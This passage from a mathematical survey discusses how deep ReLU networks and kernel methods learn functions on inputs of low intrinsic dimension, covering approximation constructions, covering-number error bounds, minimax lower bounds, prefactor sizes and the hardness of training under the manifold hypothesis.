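For the Laplace kernel, $d_K$ and $d_\varrho$ are also equal on typical fractals, although Takhanov concludes that $d_K$ is probably smaller there. To show this, take $m$ points of the set that are pairwise more than $r$ apart, and put a smooth bump of height 1 on each, with supports that don't overlap. Because the norm measures $(D+1)/2$ derivatives, a combination of the bumps with coefficients $c_i$ has squared norm at most $(C/r)\sum_i c_i^2$, where $C$ depends only on $D$.

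For any subspace of dimension at most $m/2$, some combination $f$ with $\sum_i c_i^2 = 1$ is perpendicular to the subspace and has $|c_i| \ge 1/\sqrt2$ at one of the points $x_i$. The value $f(x_i)$ is the inner product of $f$ with $k(x_i,\cdot)$, and only the part of $k(x_i,\cdot)$ perpendicular to the subspace contributes to it. That part therefore has norm at least $\sqrt{r/(2C)}$. If $m$ grows like $r^{-d}$, the widths can't shrink faster than $m^{-1/(2d)}$, so $d_K \ge 2d = d_\varrho$.

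The gaps in the table must then come from the small number of functions, at most 300. In the Menger sponge, 300 well-spread points are roughly an eighth of its side apart, so the fit reaches only about the second step of the construction. Takhanov also computed lower bounds on the widths from eigenvalues and found nearly the same slopes, which supports the estimates over this range but not in the limit. This range is still relevant to learning, because the terms of the error bound balance at fewer than $\sqrt n$ directions, or fewer than 245 for 60,000 examples. The measured slopes may therefore describe a real learning curve better than the limit does.

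## Deep ReLU networks

A kernel method works in one function space and uses a penalty to limit which functions it can reach. With a neural network, the learner instead controls the size of the function class by choosing the size of the network. A larger network can approximate the target more closely, but it can also fit more of the noise. If the inputs lie in a set of low intrinsic dimension, a fairly small network is enough to approximate the target well.

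A *ReLU network* passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds an offset and, except in the last layer, replaces a negative result by zero. In this section $L$ is the *depth*, or number of layers (not a Lipschitz constant), $N$ is the *width*, the largest number of units in a layer, and $W$ is the number of non-zero weights and offsets. In a *dense* network every weight may be non-zero, so $W$ is of order $N^2L$. In a *sparse* network $W$ is much smaller.

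### Approximation error and statistical error

Suppose that the training and test errors of every network in a class $\mathcal F$ differ by at most $s$, and that the fitted network's training error is at most $o$ above the lowest in the class. For any network $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

$$\text{test}(\hat f) \le \text{train}(\hat f) + s \le \text{train}(f) + o + s \le \text{test}(f) + o + 2s.$$

The *approximation error* is the amount by which the test error of the best network in the class, $f$, exceeds the noise variance. Jiao and colleagues call $s$ the *statistical error* and $o$ the *optimisation error*. The theorems below assume that the learner finds the network with the lowest training error, so $o = 0$.

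For squared error, localisation gives a better bound. If some network in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere on the support, the expected error is at most of order

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\log N(1/n, \mathcal F)}{n},$$

where the distance between two networks is their largest difference on the support.

The covering number of the support determines how large the network must be to make the first term small. To approximate a target of smoothness $\beta$ to within $\varepsilon$, the network can store the coefficients of a Taylor polynomial for each cell of side about $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$. As with the averaging method, only the cells that contain inputs matter. If the support has a covering number of order $(1/r)^d$ at radius $r$, the network needs coefficients for about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ cells instead of $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$. Ignoring constants, this is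 $10^{13}$ cells instead of $10^{784}$ when $\beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $d = 13$ and $D = 784$.

### Covering a class of networks

For the second term we cover the weights. Let all weights and offsets lie between $-B$ and $B$, with $B \ge 1$, and let every unit have at most $N$ inputs. A layer can then magnify a difference between its inputs by at most a factor $NB$. If we change every weight by at most $h$, the changes build up over the layers, and the output moves by at most $h\,L(N+1)^L B^{L-1}$. A grid on the weights that is fine enough to keep this below $\eta$ gives

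$$\log N(\eta, \mathcal F) \le W\log\frac{2L(N+1)^L B^L}{\eta}.$$

Nakada and Imaizumi prove a bound of this form. (If the learner also chooses which weights are non-zero, the choice adds at most $W$ times the logarithm of the number of possible positions.)

The factor $(N+1)^L B^L$ is exponential in the depth, but because of the logarithm the entropy is only of order $WL\log(NB)$.

The entropy still has to be well below the sample size. For the earlier network with 88,701 parameters, taking $B = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$ gives an entropy bound of about 2.3 million, so the error bound is useless with MNIST's 60,000 images. The theory in this section covers networks with fewer non-zero weights than there are examples.

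### Charts on a manifold

The first results of this kind assumed that the inputs lie on a smooth manifold. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved one in 2019. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric regression on low-dimensional manifolds using deep ReLU networks*, independently proved another, and had published the approximation part in 2019. Both proofs use *charts*, which are maps that give each point in a piece of the manifold $d$ coordinates. Chen and colleagues construct the network as follows:

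1. Cover the manifold by balls of radius at most a quarter of its reach. Within each ball, projecting the manifold onto the tangent space at the centre is one-to-one, so the projection is a chart. It is also linear, so a single layer can compute it.
2. For every ball, approximate the squared distance from the input to the centre. From this, compute a number that is 1 inside the ball, 0 outside, and falls from 1 to 0 in a thin shell at the edge.
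3. Write the target as a sum of smooth pieces, each of which vanishes outside one ball. In the coordinates of that ball's chart, approximate the piece by Taylor polynomials on a grid of about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ cells.
4. Multiply each ball's result from step 3 by its number from step 2, and add up the products.

Without step 2, the network would apply the wrong polynomial to any distant part of the manifold that projects onto the same coordinates.

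Polynomials and the products in step 4 need multiplication, but a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions. It can approximate a product through the identity $ab = \frac14\big((a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\big)$ if it can approximate squares. Let $g$ be the function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 on $[0, \frac12]$ and falls back to 0 on $[\frac12, 1]$. Applying $g$ to its own output $k$ times in all gives a sawtooth $g_k$ with $2^{k-1}$ teeth, and

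$$\Big|x^2 - \Big(x - \sum_{k=1}^m \frac{g_k(x)}{4^k}\Big)\Big| \le 4^{-(m+1)} \quad \text{for } 0 \le x \le 1.$$

Nine steps bring the error below one millionth. In general, the number of layers grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The complete network has on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon) + D\log(1/\varepsilon) + D\log D$ weights. The ambient dimension adds to the size but does not appear in the exponent. With $n$ examples, the expected error is at most of order

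$$\left(n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + \frac Dn\right)\log^3 n.$$

The theorem applies when $\beta > 1$. Its constant depends on $\log D$ and on the manifold, partly through the number of charts. The coiled wire, for example, has length 126 and reach 0.01, so covering it takes about 25,000 balls of radius 0.0025.

Schmidt-Hieber's rate has the same exponent. According to Chen and colleagues, his proof assumes that smooth charts exist and that their derivatives are bounded up to order $\beta D/d$. For $\beta = 2$, $D = 784$ and $d = 13$, that order is about 120. Projections onto tangent spaces make this assumption unnecessary.

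### Cubes instead of charts

A fractal has no tangent spaces, so it has no charts of this kind. Nakada and Imaizumi work directly with a cover of the support by cubes in the surrounding space, which requires no smoothness of the support. The target must have smoothness $\beta$ on the whole cube $[0,1]^D$, with values between $-M$ and $M$. Their network works as follows:

1. Take a smallest cover of the support by cubes of side $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small multiple of $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$. There are at most about $\gamma^{-d}$ cubes.
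2. For each cube, compute a Taylor polynomial of the target around a point in the cube. All cubes use the same powers of the coordinates, so the network computes these once, and the weights of a single wide layer hold the coefficients for every cube.
3. Switch each polynomial off away from its cube.
4. Combine the results.

For step 3, the network computes a trapezoid $t_j(x_j)$ for each coordinate, which is 1 along the cube's side and falls to 0 within a distance $\gamma/2$ of it. Adding a constant to the target makes all polynomial values $y$ lie between 0 and $2M+2$. The network then outputs

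$$(2M+2)\,\max\left\{0,\ \sum_{j=1}^D t_j(x_j) + \frac{y}{2M+2} - D\right\}.$$

This construction needs no multiplication. Inside the cube, the trapezoids add up to $D$, so the output is exactly $y$. At a distance of $\gamma/2$ or more from the cube, at least one trapezoid is 0, so the expression after the comma is at most 0 and the output is 0.

Step 4 is harder because neighbouring trapezoids overlap, so a plain sum would count some polynomials twice. Taking the maximum avoids this. At an input $x$, the polynomial for the cube containing $x$ is accurate. The neighbours' outputs can't exceed their own polynomials, which are also accurate at $x$ because $x$ is close to their cubes. The largest output is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the target.

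But a network finds the maximum of many numbers by comparing them in pairs over several rounds, and comparing the outputs of all cubes would take a number of rounds that grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Nakada and Imaizumi instead sort the cubes into at most $5^D$ groups, with cubes in the same group at least $\gamma$ apart. The trapezoids within a group then don't overlap, so the network can add their outputs in one layer and take the maximum only over the groups.

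$5^D$ groups are enough if we put each cube into the first group where it is at least $\gamma$ away from all cubes already there. If some cube fit into none of the groups, each group would contain a cube less than $\gamma$ away from it. These cubes and the original one, $5^D + 1$ in total, would all lie in a cube of side $5\gamma$. But $5^D$ cubes of side $\gamma$ cover that larger cube, so the cover would not be a smallest one.

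The maximum over the groups takes at most $\log_2 5^D \approx 2.3D$ rounds, however small $\varepsilon$ is, which is 1,821 rounds for MNIST's 784 coordinates. The paper's count of weights also includes a term of order $5^D$, or $10^{548}$ for MNIST, and the theorem holds only when $\varepsilon$ is small enough to make this term negligible. With $\beta = 1$ and $d = 13$, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about $10^{-42}$. We can avoid this restriction by dropping the empty groups, since there are never more non-empty groups than cubes. With $10^{13}$ cubes, 44 rounds are enough.

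The network therefore needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ weights for accuracy $\varepsilon$, at a depth that doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

### Balancing the two errors

With $W = \varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the sum of the two errors is

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}}{n}.$$

The terms are equal at $\varepsilon = n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The network then has $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ weights, and the error is of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

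For a Lipschitz target with $d = 13$ and $n = 60{,}000$, the squared approximation error and the statistical term balance at about 14,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 0.48$, where each is 0.23. Using four times as many weights reduces the squared approximation error to 0.19 but raises the statistical term to 0.92. If $d$ were 784, the two terms would balance at $\varepsilon = 0.99$, and the network would do hardly better than a constant.

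Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem gives this rate with an extra factor $(1 + \log n)^2$, and it holds with probability at least $1 - 2\exp(-n^{d/(2\beta+d)})$. Because of this factor, when $\beta = 1$ and $d = 13$ the bound increases with the sample size up to about 1.2 million examples before falling.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate than $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ if an adversary chooses both the target and an input distribution whose support has Minkowski dimension at most $d$. The theorem is correct, but this adversary can force an even slower rate. Every finite set has dimension 0, so for each $n$ the adversary may choose a fine grid across the whole cube as the support. The argument with bumps and dents then gives a lower bound of $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$. The upper and lower bounds match, up to logarithms, only if we also fix the constant $C$ in $N(\varepsilon,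 A) \le C\varepsilon^{-d}$.

Their proof also has a gap. It relies on a lemma for a fixed input distribution. In the lemma, they measure the entropy of the targets by largest differences, but the minimax theorem they cite requires root-mean-square differences. The lemma fails for the earlier distribution on the rational points, whose support is the whole cube even though the error falls almost like $1/n$. Their theorem still holds because the adversary can choose a distribution without this property.

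### Dense networks of any depth

The networks in these constructions are sparse, very wide and fairly shallow. Practitioners mostly train dense networks and choose width and depth freely. Nagler and Langer, at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, proved an approximation theorem for such networks. Up to constant factors, width $N$ and depth $L + L\sqrt{\log L/\log N}$ are enough for an error of order

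$$(NL)^{-2\beta/d}$$

everywhere on the support. To halve the error for $\beta = 1$ and $d = 13$, we have to multiply $NL$ by $2^{13/2} \approx 91$, and we can do this through the width, the depth or both.

Three other groups had got part of the way in 2023. Zixuan Zhang and colleagues used sparse networks for sets that are only approximately low-dimensional. Michael Kohler, Sophie Langer and Ulrich Reif proved a result for dense networks on manifolds. Yuling Jiao, Guohao Shen and colleagues allowed dense networks of flexible depth, but for general sets they needed networks larger by a power. Nagler and Langer compare what each result requires for an error of $(NL)^{-2\beta/d}$, where $L = 1$ if the depth is not adjustable:

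| Result | Support | Weights | Width | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber; Chen and colleagues | smooth manifold | sparse | $N^2$ | $\log N$ |
| Nakada and Imaizumi | Minkowski dimension $d$ | sparse | $N^2$ | bounded |
| Zhang and colleagues | approximately dimension $d$ | sparse | $N^2$ | bounded |
| Kohler, Langer and Reif | smooth manifold | dense | $N$ | $\log N$ |
| Jiao, Shen and colleagues | smooth manifold | dense | $N\log N$ | $L\log L$ |
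| Jiao, Shen and colleagues | Minkowski dimension $d$ | dense | $N^c\log N$, $c$ large | $L^c\log L$ |
| Nagler and Langer | approximately dimension $d$ | dense | $N$ | $L + L\sqrt{\log L/\log N}$ |

"Approximately" means for Nagler and Langer that they use a covering bound at a single radius, $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy. Their theorem therefore still applies if a little noise thickens the support. Like Nakada and Imaizumi, they assume that the target is smooth on a full-dimensional region around the support. (They also treat targets that are compositions of simpler functions.)

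### Memorising the coefficients

Nagler and Langer divide the cube into a regular grid. Their network finds the corner of the cell that contains the input, retrieves the Taylor coefficients for that cell and evaluates the polynomial. Retrieving the coefficients is the hard step. If the inputs fill the cube, a simple formula numbers all the cells, and known techniques can store a list of coefficients in that order. But a thin set meets only a small fraction of the cells, and in general no simple formula numbers just those.

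Their solution is a theorem on memorisation. Given up to $N^2L^2$ separated points, each with a whole number attached, a network of width about $N$ and depth about $L$, up to logarithmic factors, returns the correct number at every point. The construction resembles a lookup table:

1. A linear function turns each point into a single number between 0 and 1, its *key*, so that different points have clearly different keys.
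2. A piecewise linear function turns the key into numbers whose digits list all the keys nearby, together with their attached values.
3. Further layers read out these digits, compare each listed key with the key of the input, and return the attached value when the two match.

The earlier theorem of this kind, by Gal Vardi and colleagues, needed width $N^2$ and weights that grew exponentially with the depth $L$. Such weights are a problem because the entropy bound contains their logarithm, which grows in proportion to $L$.

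Another obstacle is that a ReLU network is continuous, whereas the corner of the cell containing the input jumps when the input crosses a cell wall. The network's output may therefore be wrong very close to the walls. Nagler and Langer adapt a remedy that Jianfeng Lu and colleagues had used on the full cube. The network evaluates three copies of the input, shifted slightly relative to one another along one coordinate, and takes the median of the results. At most one copy can be too close to a wall in that direction, so the median lies between two accurate values or equals one of them. Repeating this for each coordinate removes the errors.

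A dense network of this size has about $N^2L$ weights but stores coefficients for about $N^2L^2$ cells, so deep networks need fewer weights than cells. A theorem that Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 applies when the parameters depend continuously on the target. As Chen and colleagues recall, it requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ parameters for targets on the $d$-dimensional cube. The theorem doesn't rule out these deep networks, because when a weight's digits store a list, a tiny change in the target can change the weight abruptly.

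A deeper network needs fewer weights to reach a given accuracy, but depth does not reduce the statistical error. The entropy of the class is of order $WL$ up to logarithmic factors, and with $W = N^2L$ this is $N^2L^2$, the number of cells. A deep narrow network and a shallow wide one with the same accuracy therefore have about the same entropy.

### The cost of not knowing the support

The entropy of Nagler and Langer's networks is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They prove that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable if one class of functions has to work for all sets of dimension $d$. For one fixed set, a class with entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ is enough, but constructing it requires knowing the set.

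An example shows where the logarithm comes from. Spread $m = \varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ points evenly over the cube. At radius $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$, covering them takes no more balls than covering a $d$-dimensional set. But neighbouring points are about $m^{-1/D} = \varepsilon^{d/(\beta D)}$ apart, which is much more than $\varepsilon^{1/\beta}$. A target of smoothness $\beta$ can therefore vary independently at each point over a range of order $\varepsilon^{d/D}$, which leaves about $\varepsilon^{-(1-d/D)}$ values that differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The entropy is then of order

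$$\left(1 - \frac dD\right)\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}\log\frac1\varepsilon.$$

A connected set avoids this logarithm, as the count of Lipschitz functions showed, because the points of a fine net then have close neighbours.

For regression, the resulting bound on the expected squared error is of order

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, $d = 13$ and 60,000 examples, the logarithm multiplies the bound by 1.4, whereas the factor $(1+\log n)^2$ would multiply it by 144. The improvement also matters without any low-dimensional structure. Earlier bounds for dense networks had a factor of at least $(\log n)^4$. Nagler and Langer point out that, for Lipschitz targets on ten coordinates, such a bound grows until $n$ exceeds $10^{10}$, while theirs falls from $n = 3$ on.

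### A limit for every class of predictors

Tan, Mukherjee and colleagues show in *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds*, presented in 2026, that for a wide range of classes, a cleverer architecture cannot approximate functions on a manifold with far less complexity. They measure the complexity of a class by its *pseudo-dimension*, the largest number of points at which we can set thresholds so that functions in the class realise every pattern of values above and below them. The functions $ax + b$ of one variable have pseudo-dimension 2, because a straight line can take any values at two points but cannot realise every pattern at three. If the middle threshold lies on or above the line joining the outer two, no straight line passes below the outer thresholds and above the middle one. If it lies below that line, no straight line passes above the outer thresholds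 and below the middle one.

The targets are functions on a compact $d$-dimensional manifold whose derivatives up to order $k$ are bounded on average, known as a *Sobolev ball*. For any class of pseudo-dimension $m$, some target in the ball is at a distance of at least order

$$(m + \log m)^{-k/d}$$

from every function in the class. Since $\log m$ is smaller than $m$, this is the same order as $m^{-k/d}$. The constant depends on the manifold's own geometry, such as its volume and curvature, and not on the space around it. Tan and colleagues give it explicitly for $k = 1$.

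The proof for $k = 1$ uses bumps and dents again. A manifold of volume $V$ can contain about $V/r^d$ disjoint balls of radius $r$. By placing a bump or a dent in each, we can construct a set of targets that are pairwise far apart and whose number is exponential in $V/r^d$. If every target were close to some function in the class, the class would contain equally many well-separated functions. But a class of pseudo-dimension $m$ contains at most about $C^m$ such functions, for some constant $C$. So if $m$ is below some constant multiple of $V/r^d$, some target differs from every function in the class by an amount of order $r$.

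In 2019, Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved that the pseudo-dimension of ReLU networks is at most of order $WL\log W$, so the bound applies to these networks. For dense networks, $WL\log W$ is $N^2L^2$ up to logarithms, so the error on any such manifold is at least about $(NL)^{-2k/d}$. This matches Nagler and Langer's upper bound for $\beta = k$, again up to logarithms. Depth therefore can't improve the rate much beyond what storing lists in the digits of the weights achieves.

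Tan and colleagues conclude that their result also gives a lower bound on the generalisation error, but this doesn't follow from the approximation bound alone, because a learner can always reduce the approximation error by choosing a larger class. The noise in the examples limits how large a class is worth using, and a lower bound for learning has to account for that noise, as the argument with Fano's inequality does.

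## Constants, training and the target function

The theorems on ReLU networks give a learning rate whose exponent doesn't depend on $D$, but they leave open how large the prefactor is and whether training can find the network they assume. A fast rate can also come from the structure of the target function rather than from the inputs.

### The factor $D^d$

Nakada and Imaizumi use a network with about $C_1\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ weights to approximate a target of smoothness $\beta$ to within $\varepsilon$, and the constant $C_1$ contains a factor $D^d$. For MNIST, $D = 784$ and we can take $d = 14$, just above their estimate of 13.12 for the intrinsic dimension, so this factor is about $3 \times 10^{40}$.

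The factor comes from the size of the cubes in their cover. Within distance $r$ of a point in the maximum norm, they bound the difference between the target and its Taylor polynomial by $D^\beta M r^\beta$, where $M$ limits the size of the target and its derivatives. To keep this difference below $\varepsilon$, they choose cubes of side

$$\gamma = \frac1D\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{3M}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

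The number of cubes is of order $\gamma^{-d}$, so the $1/D$ in the side turns into $D^d$ in the count.

For a Lipschitz target, balancing $\varepsilon^2$ against $K\varepsilon^{-d}/n$ gives an error of order $(K/n)^{2/(2+d)}$. With $K = 784^{14}$, the constant multiplies the error by about 116,000. The bound still shrinks at the promised rate as $n$ grows, but it falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $K$, which is larger than any dataset.

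Part of the factor is an artefact. If we write $\beta = k + \gamma'$ with $k$ a whole number and $0 < \gamma' \le 1$, a direct estimate of the Taylor remainder has $D^k/k!$ in place of $D^\beta$. For a Lipschitz target, $k = 0$ and the factor disappears. But Nakada and Imaizumi measure smoothness in the maximum norm, so $M$ must bound the change in the output when all 784 pixels change at once. A target with Lipschitz constant 1 in the Euclidean norm can have a constant of $\sqrt{784} = 28$ in the maximum norm. The number of cubes includes the factor $M^d$, so with $M = 28$ and $d = 14$, a factor of about $2 \times 10^{20}$ can remain.

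$C_1$ is part of an upper bound, so real networks may need far fewer weights. For the problem with 13 real coordinates and 771 appended zeros, the theorem's bound includes a factor of $784^{14}$. But if a network ignores the zeros, the problem has $D = 13$ and the same factor is $13^{14}$, almost $10^{25}$ times smaller.

### A random projection

In 2023, Yuling Jiao, Guohao Shen and colleagues reduced the prefactor in a different way, using a random linear map from the $D$ coordinates to a smaller number $D'$. The map nearly preserves the distances between inputs, so a Lipschitz target is also a Lipschitz function of the projected input, with a slightly larger constant. The network computes the projection in its first layer and then approximates the new function on a cube with $D'$ coordinates, so the estimates for the remaining layers involve $D'$ instead of $D$. The drawback is that the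 exponent contains $D'$ instead of $d$, because the construction fills this cube with cells.

By a standard form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection of $N$ points to $D'$ dimensions changes no squared distance by more than half if $D' \ge 48\ln N$. For a net of $10^{13}$ inputs this bound is about 1,440, which exceeds MNIST's 784 coordinates, so the guarantee does not reduce the dimension of MNIST. It does reduce the number of coordinates for much larger images, but an exponent of $2/(2 + 1{,}440)$ is still too small to escape the curse of dimensionality.

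Nagler and Langer restore the exponent $d$ for dense networks but don't track the constants, which they note typically depend exponentially on dimension and smoothness in such results. I don't know of a theorem for general low-dimensional sets that has both the right exponent and a prefactor small enough for the bound to be useful for images.

### Finding the network

Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem applies to the predictor with the lowest training error in its class. They acknowledge that computing this predictor isn't straightforward, because the training error is not a convex function of the weights, and suggest approximating it by training from several starting points.

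*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) examines when low-dimensional inputs make this computation feasible. The manifold's dimension $d$ stays fixed while $D$ grows, the target is itself a ReLU network, and the outputs have no noise. Learning counts as efficient if the time and the number of examples grow at most polynomially in $D$ and in the inverse of the allowed error.

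Their main negative result concerns *statistical query* algorithms. Such an algorithm submits a function of input and output with values between $-1$ and $1$, and receives the function's mean over the distribution, up to an error of $\tau$. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent is a typical case, since each component of a gradient is a mean of this kind.

The hard inputs lie on a smooth version of the Gray-code curve that visits the corners of a cube. To give the curve reach $R$, Kiani and colleagues repeat every binary digit $\lceil 4R^2\rceil$ times. Each step of the code then changes that many coordinates together, which lets the curve turn in arcs of radius $R$. For $D = 784$ and $R = 1$, this leaves 196 independent digits and a curve that passes near $2^{196} \approx 10^{59}$ corners.

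The targets are *parity functions*, which indicate whether a chosen subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones. In the code, the last digits change most often, so the first 98 digits are exactly 0 or 1 at almost every point of the curve, and all their combinations are about equally common. A network with one hidden layer can compute a parity as a zigzag function of the sum of the chosen digits.

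Parities of two different subsets agree on half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of the subsets. With $\tau = 0.01$, this argument gives a lower bound of more than $10^{23}$ queries for our 196-digit curve. In general, the bound is exponential in a power of $D$ whenever the reach grows like $D^\alpha$ with $\alpha < 1/2$.

A statistical query algorithm can't find the target, even though 110 random examples are almost always enough to determine it. A wrong subset gives the right answer on a random example with probability about one half, and there are $2^{98}$ subsets of the first 98 digits. The chance that any wrong subset fits all 110 examples is therefore at most about $2^{98} \cdot 2^{-110}$, or 0.02%.

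Other algorithms can find the subset quickly. A parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination works on noise-free examples, though it fails once noise flips some of the outputs. Because such algorithms exist, Kiani and colleagues add a second theorem, with different targets, that covers every polynomial-time algorithm but relies on a cryptographic assumption.

The assumption concerns a generator proposed by Oded Goldreich, which computes each output bit by applying one fixed rule to a few randomly chosen input bits. It states that for any polynomial output length, there is a rule whose outputs no polynomial-time test can reliably tell from random bits. This would be false if P equalled NP, so proving it would also prove that P does not equal NP. An attack that takes more than polynomial time would not contradict the assumption, even if it were much faster than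 trying all inputs. The statistical query theorem needs no such assumption.

### When learning becomes feasible

Kiani and colleagues prove their positive result with a nearest-neighbour argument. They call a manifold *efficiently sampleable* if polynomially many examples are enough for almost every new input to be close to one of them. If the target function is a network of fixed depth with polynomially bounded width and weights, its Lipschitz constant is polynomial in $D$, so the learner can predict accurately enough by copying the output of the nearest example, without training a network.

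Several geometric conditions guarantee this. One is a positive lower bound on the Ricci curvature, which limits how quickly volume grows with radius inside the manifold. For $d \ge 2$, this keeps the manifold's diameter and volume bounded as $D$ grows. Every curve satisfies the condition trivially, including the Gray-code curve. A negative lower bound also suffices if the manifold's radius grows no faster than $\log D$.

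A third condition is a reach that grows faster than $\sqrt D$, which Kiani and colleagues present as evidence that their negative result is nearly tight. But no closed manifold in the unit cube can have such a reach. At its farthest point from the cube's centre, a closed manifold bends at least as sharply as the sphere that passes through that point and has the same centre as the cube. This sphere has a radius of at most $\sqrt D/2$, so the manifold's reach is also at most $\sqrt D/2$. Only manifolds with an edge, such as nearly flat sheets, can have a larger reach.

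The covering number grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ in both the feasible and the hard cases, but the constant is polynomial in $D$ for the sampleable manifolds and exponential in $D$ for the Gray-code curves. Even with a polynomial constant, the number of examples needed can be impractically large. If the target network has Lipschitz constant 100 and we want an error of 0.1, neighbours must be within 0.001, which for $d = 13$ requires on the order of $10^{39}$ examples.

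The experiments agree with both results. With inputs on a 10-dimensional sphere and 1,000 training examples, networks reached a low test error at every $D$ tested. On the Gray-code curve with reach 0.5, networks learned parities only when $D$ was small, even though each training step used fresh examples.

### What gradient descent reaches

These results concern the worst-case target function. Liang and colleagues instead study which networks gradient descent can settle on. If the training error curves too sharply at some setting of the weights, each step overshoots by more than the last, so gradient descent can settle only where the curvature in every direction is at most 2 divided by the step size.

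For two-layer ReLU networks that satisfy this condition, they bound the gap between training and test error. If the inputs are spread evenly over several $d$-dimensional balls, each in its own flat subspace, the gap is at most of order $n^{-1/(2d+4)}$ regardless of the number of units, though the constant may depend on $D$. For $d = 13$ the exponent is $-1/30$, so halving the bound requires about a billion times as many examples.

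On a sphere, the condition does not prevent overfitting. For outputs between $-1$ and 1, Liang and colleagues construct a network with at most $n$ hidden units that fits any $n$ distinct points exactly, with curvature at most $1 + 3/n$. A hyperplane can separate any one of these points from the others, so each training input can have a hidden unit that is active only on that input. Such a unit affects only one of the $n$ examples, so it adds very little to the average curvature.

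A circle is a sphere of dimension 1, and it has the same dimension as a line segment by every definition used so far. But stable memorising networks exist for points on a circle, and the theorem limits memorisation on segments. For this kind of training, it therefore matters whether the low-dimensional set is flat, and a small covering number isn't enough.

Liang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 units in 50 dimensions on outputs with noise of variance 1. When the inputs were spread over a sphere, the mean squared distance between the fitted values and the true target at the training inputs was 1.02, so the network had memorised the noise. For inputs on 20 lines, the distance was 0.07. In another experiment with 20 lines, changing the ambient dimension from 10 to 500 hardly affected the slope of the error curve. The theorem's constant is much less encouraging, because it contains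 $J^{4/d}$ for $J$ balls, which is 160,000 for 20 lines.

They also compared MNIST images with Gaussian inputs, using the same target predictor and 30,000 examples. The network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST it did not do so for tens of thousands of steps. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because MNIST images don't lie exactly on a few flat pieces. Gaussian inputs also differ from images in more than dimension, so dimension may not fully explain the result.

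### Uniform bounds for large networks

A more general objection applies to any uniform bound, meaning one that holds for every predictor in a class. If the class can fit arbitrary labels on twice as many points as the sample contains, it includes a predictor that is right on the sample and wrong on all the other points. A uniform bound must be large enough to cover this predictor. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that standard networks easily fit random labels. For such networks, a uniform bound can be correct and still exceed the largest possible error.

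The theorems for sparse networks avoid this problem because they cover only networks with fewer weights than examples, but people usually train much larger ones.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each predictor its own complexity. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution $\pi$ over predictors. If $B(f,\eta)$ is the set of predictors within distance $\eta$ of $f$, the gap for $f$ is, with high probability, at most a constant times

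$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(1/\pi(B(f,\eta))\big)}{n}},$$

plus a small term for the probability of failure. The bound holds for all $f$ simultaneously, with the best $\eta$ for each.

Covering numbers are a special case. If $\pi$ gives equal probability to the $N$ centres of an $\eta$-net, every ball $B(f,\eta)$ contains a centre, so it has probability at least $1/N$. The complexity is then at most $\log N$, as in the bound from a single net. A different $\pi$ can put more probability near the predictors that training tends to find, which gives them a much smaller complexity, while predictors that memorise keep a large one.

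For deep networks, Li and Xu arrive at a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(N_l + N_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}}$$

up to logarithms, where $N_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$ and $r_l$ is roughly the number of directions in which that layer's outputs vary across the data. Layer 0 is the input. For the network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, suppose that the inputs vary in 30 directions and each hidden layer in 10. With 60,000 examples the square root is 0.70, before any constants. If the inputs used all 784 directions, it would be above 3.

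The $r_l$ count straight directions, so a single curve that winds through all 784 directions is as bad for the bound as the full cube. As with Liang and colleagues' theorem, flatness matters more than the covering number of the inputs. Li and Xu report that larger networks often have a smaller bound because their layers use fewer directions after training. But their unconditional theorem also depends on the unknown distribution. A version that depends only on the training sample needs an extra condition, and deriving that condition from natural properties of the features is an open problem.

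### Fast rates without low-dimensional inputs

Even when the inputs fill the whole cube, the rate can still be fast if the target is simple. For example, an additive target, which is a sum of $D$ functions of one coordinate each, has minimax rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, the same as for one-dimensional inputs.

Another example is the *Barron class*, which Andrew Barron introduced in the 1990s. Write the target as a combination of waves with frequency vectors $w$ and weights $a(w)$, and require that

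$$\int \|w\|\,|a(w)|\,dw \le C.$$

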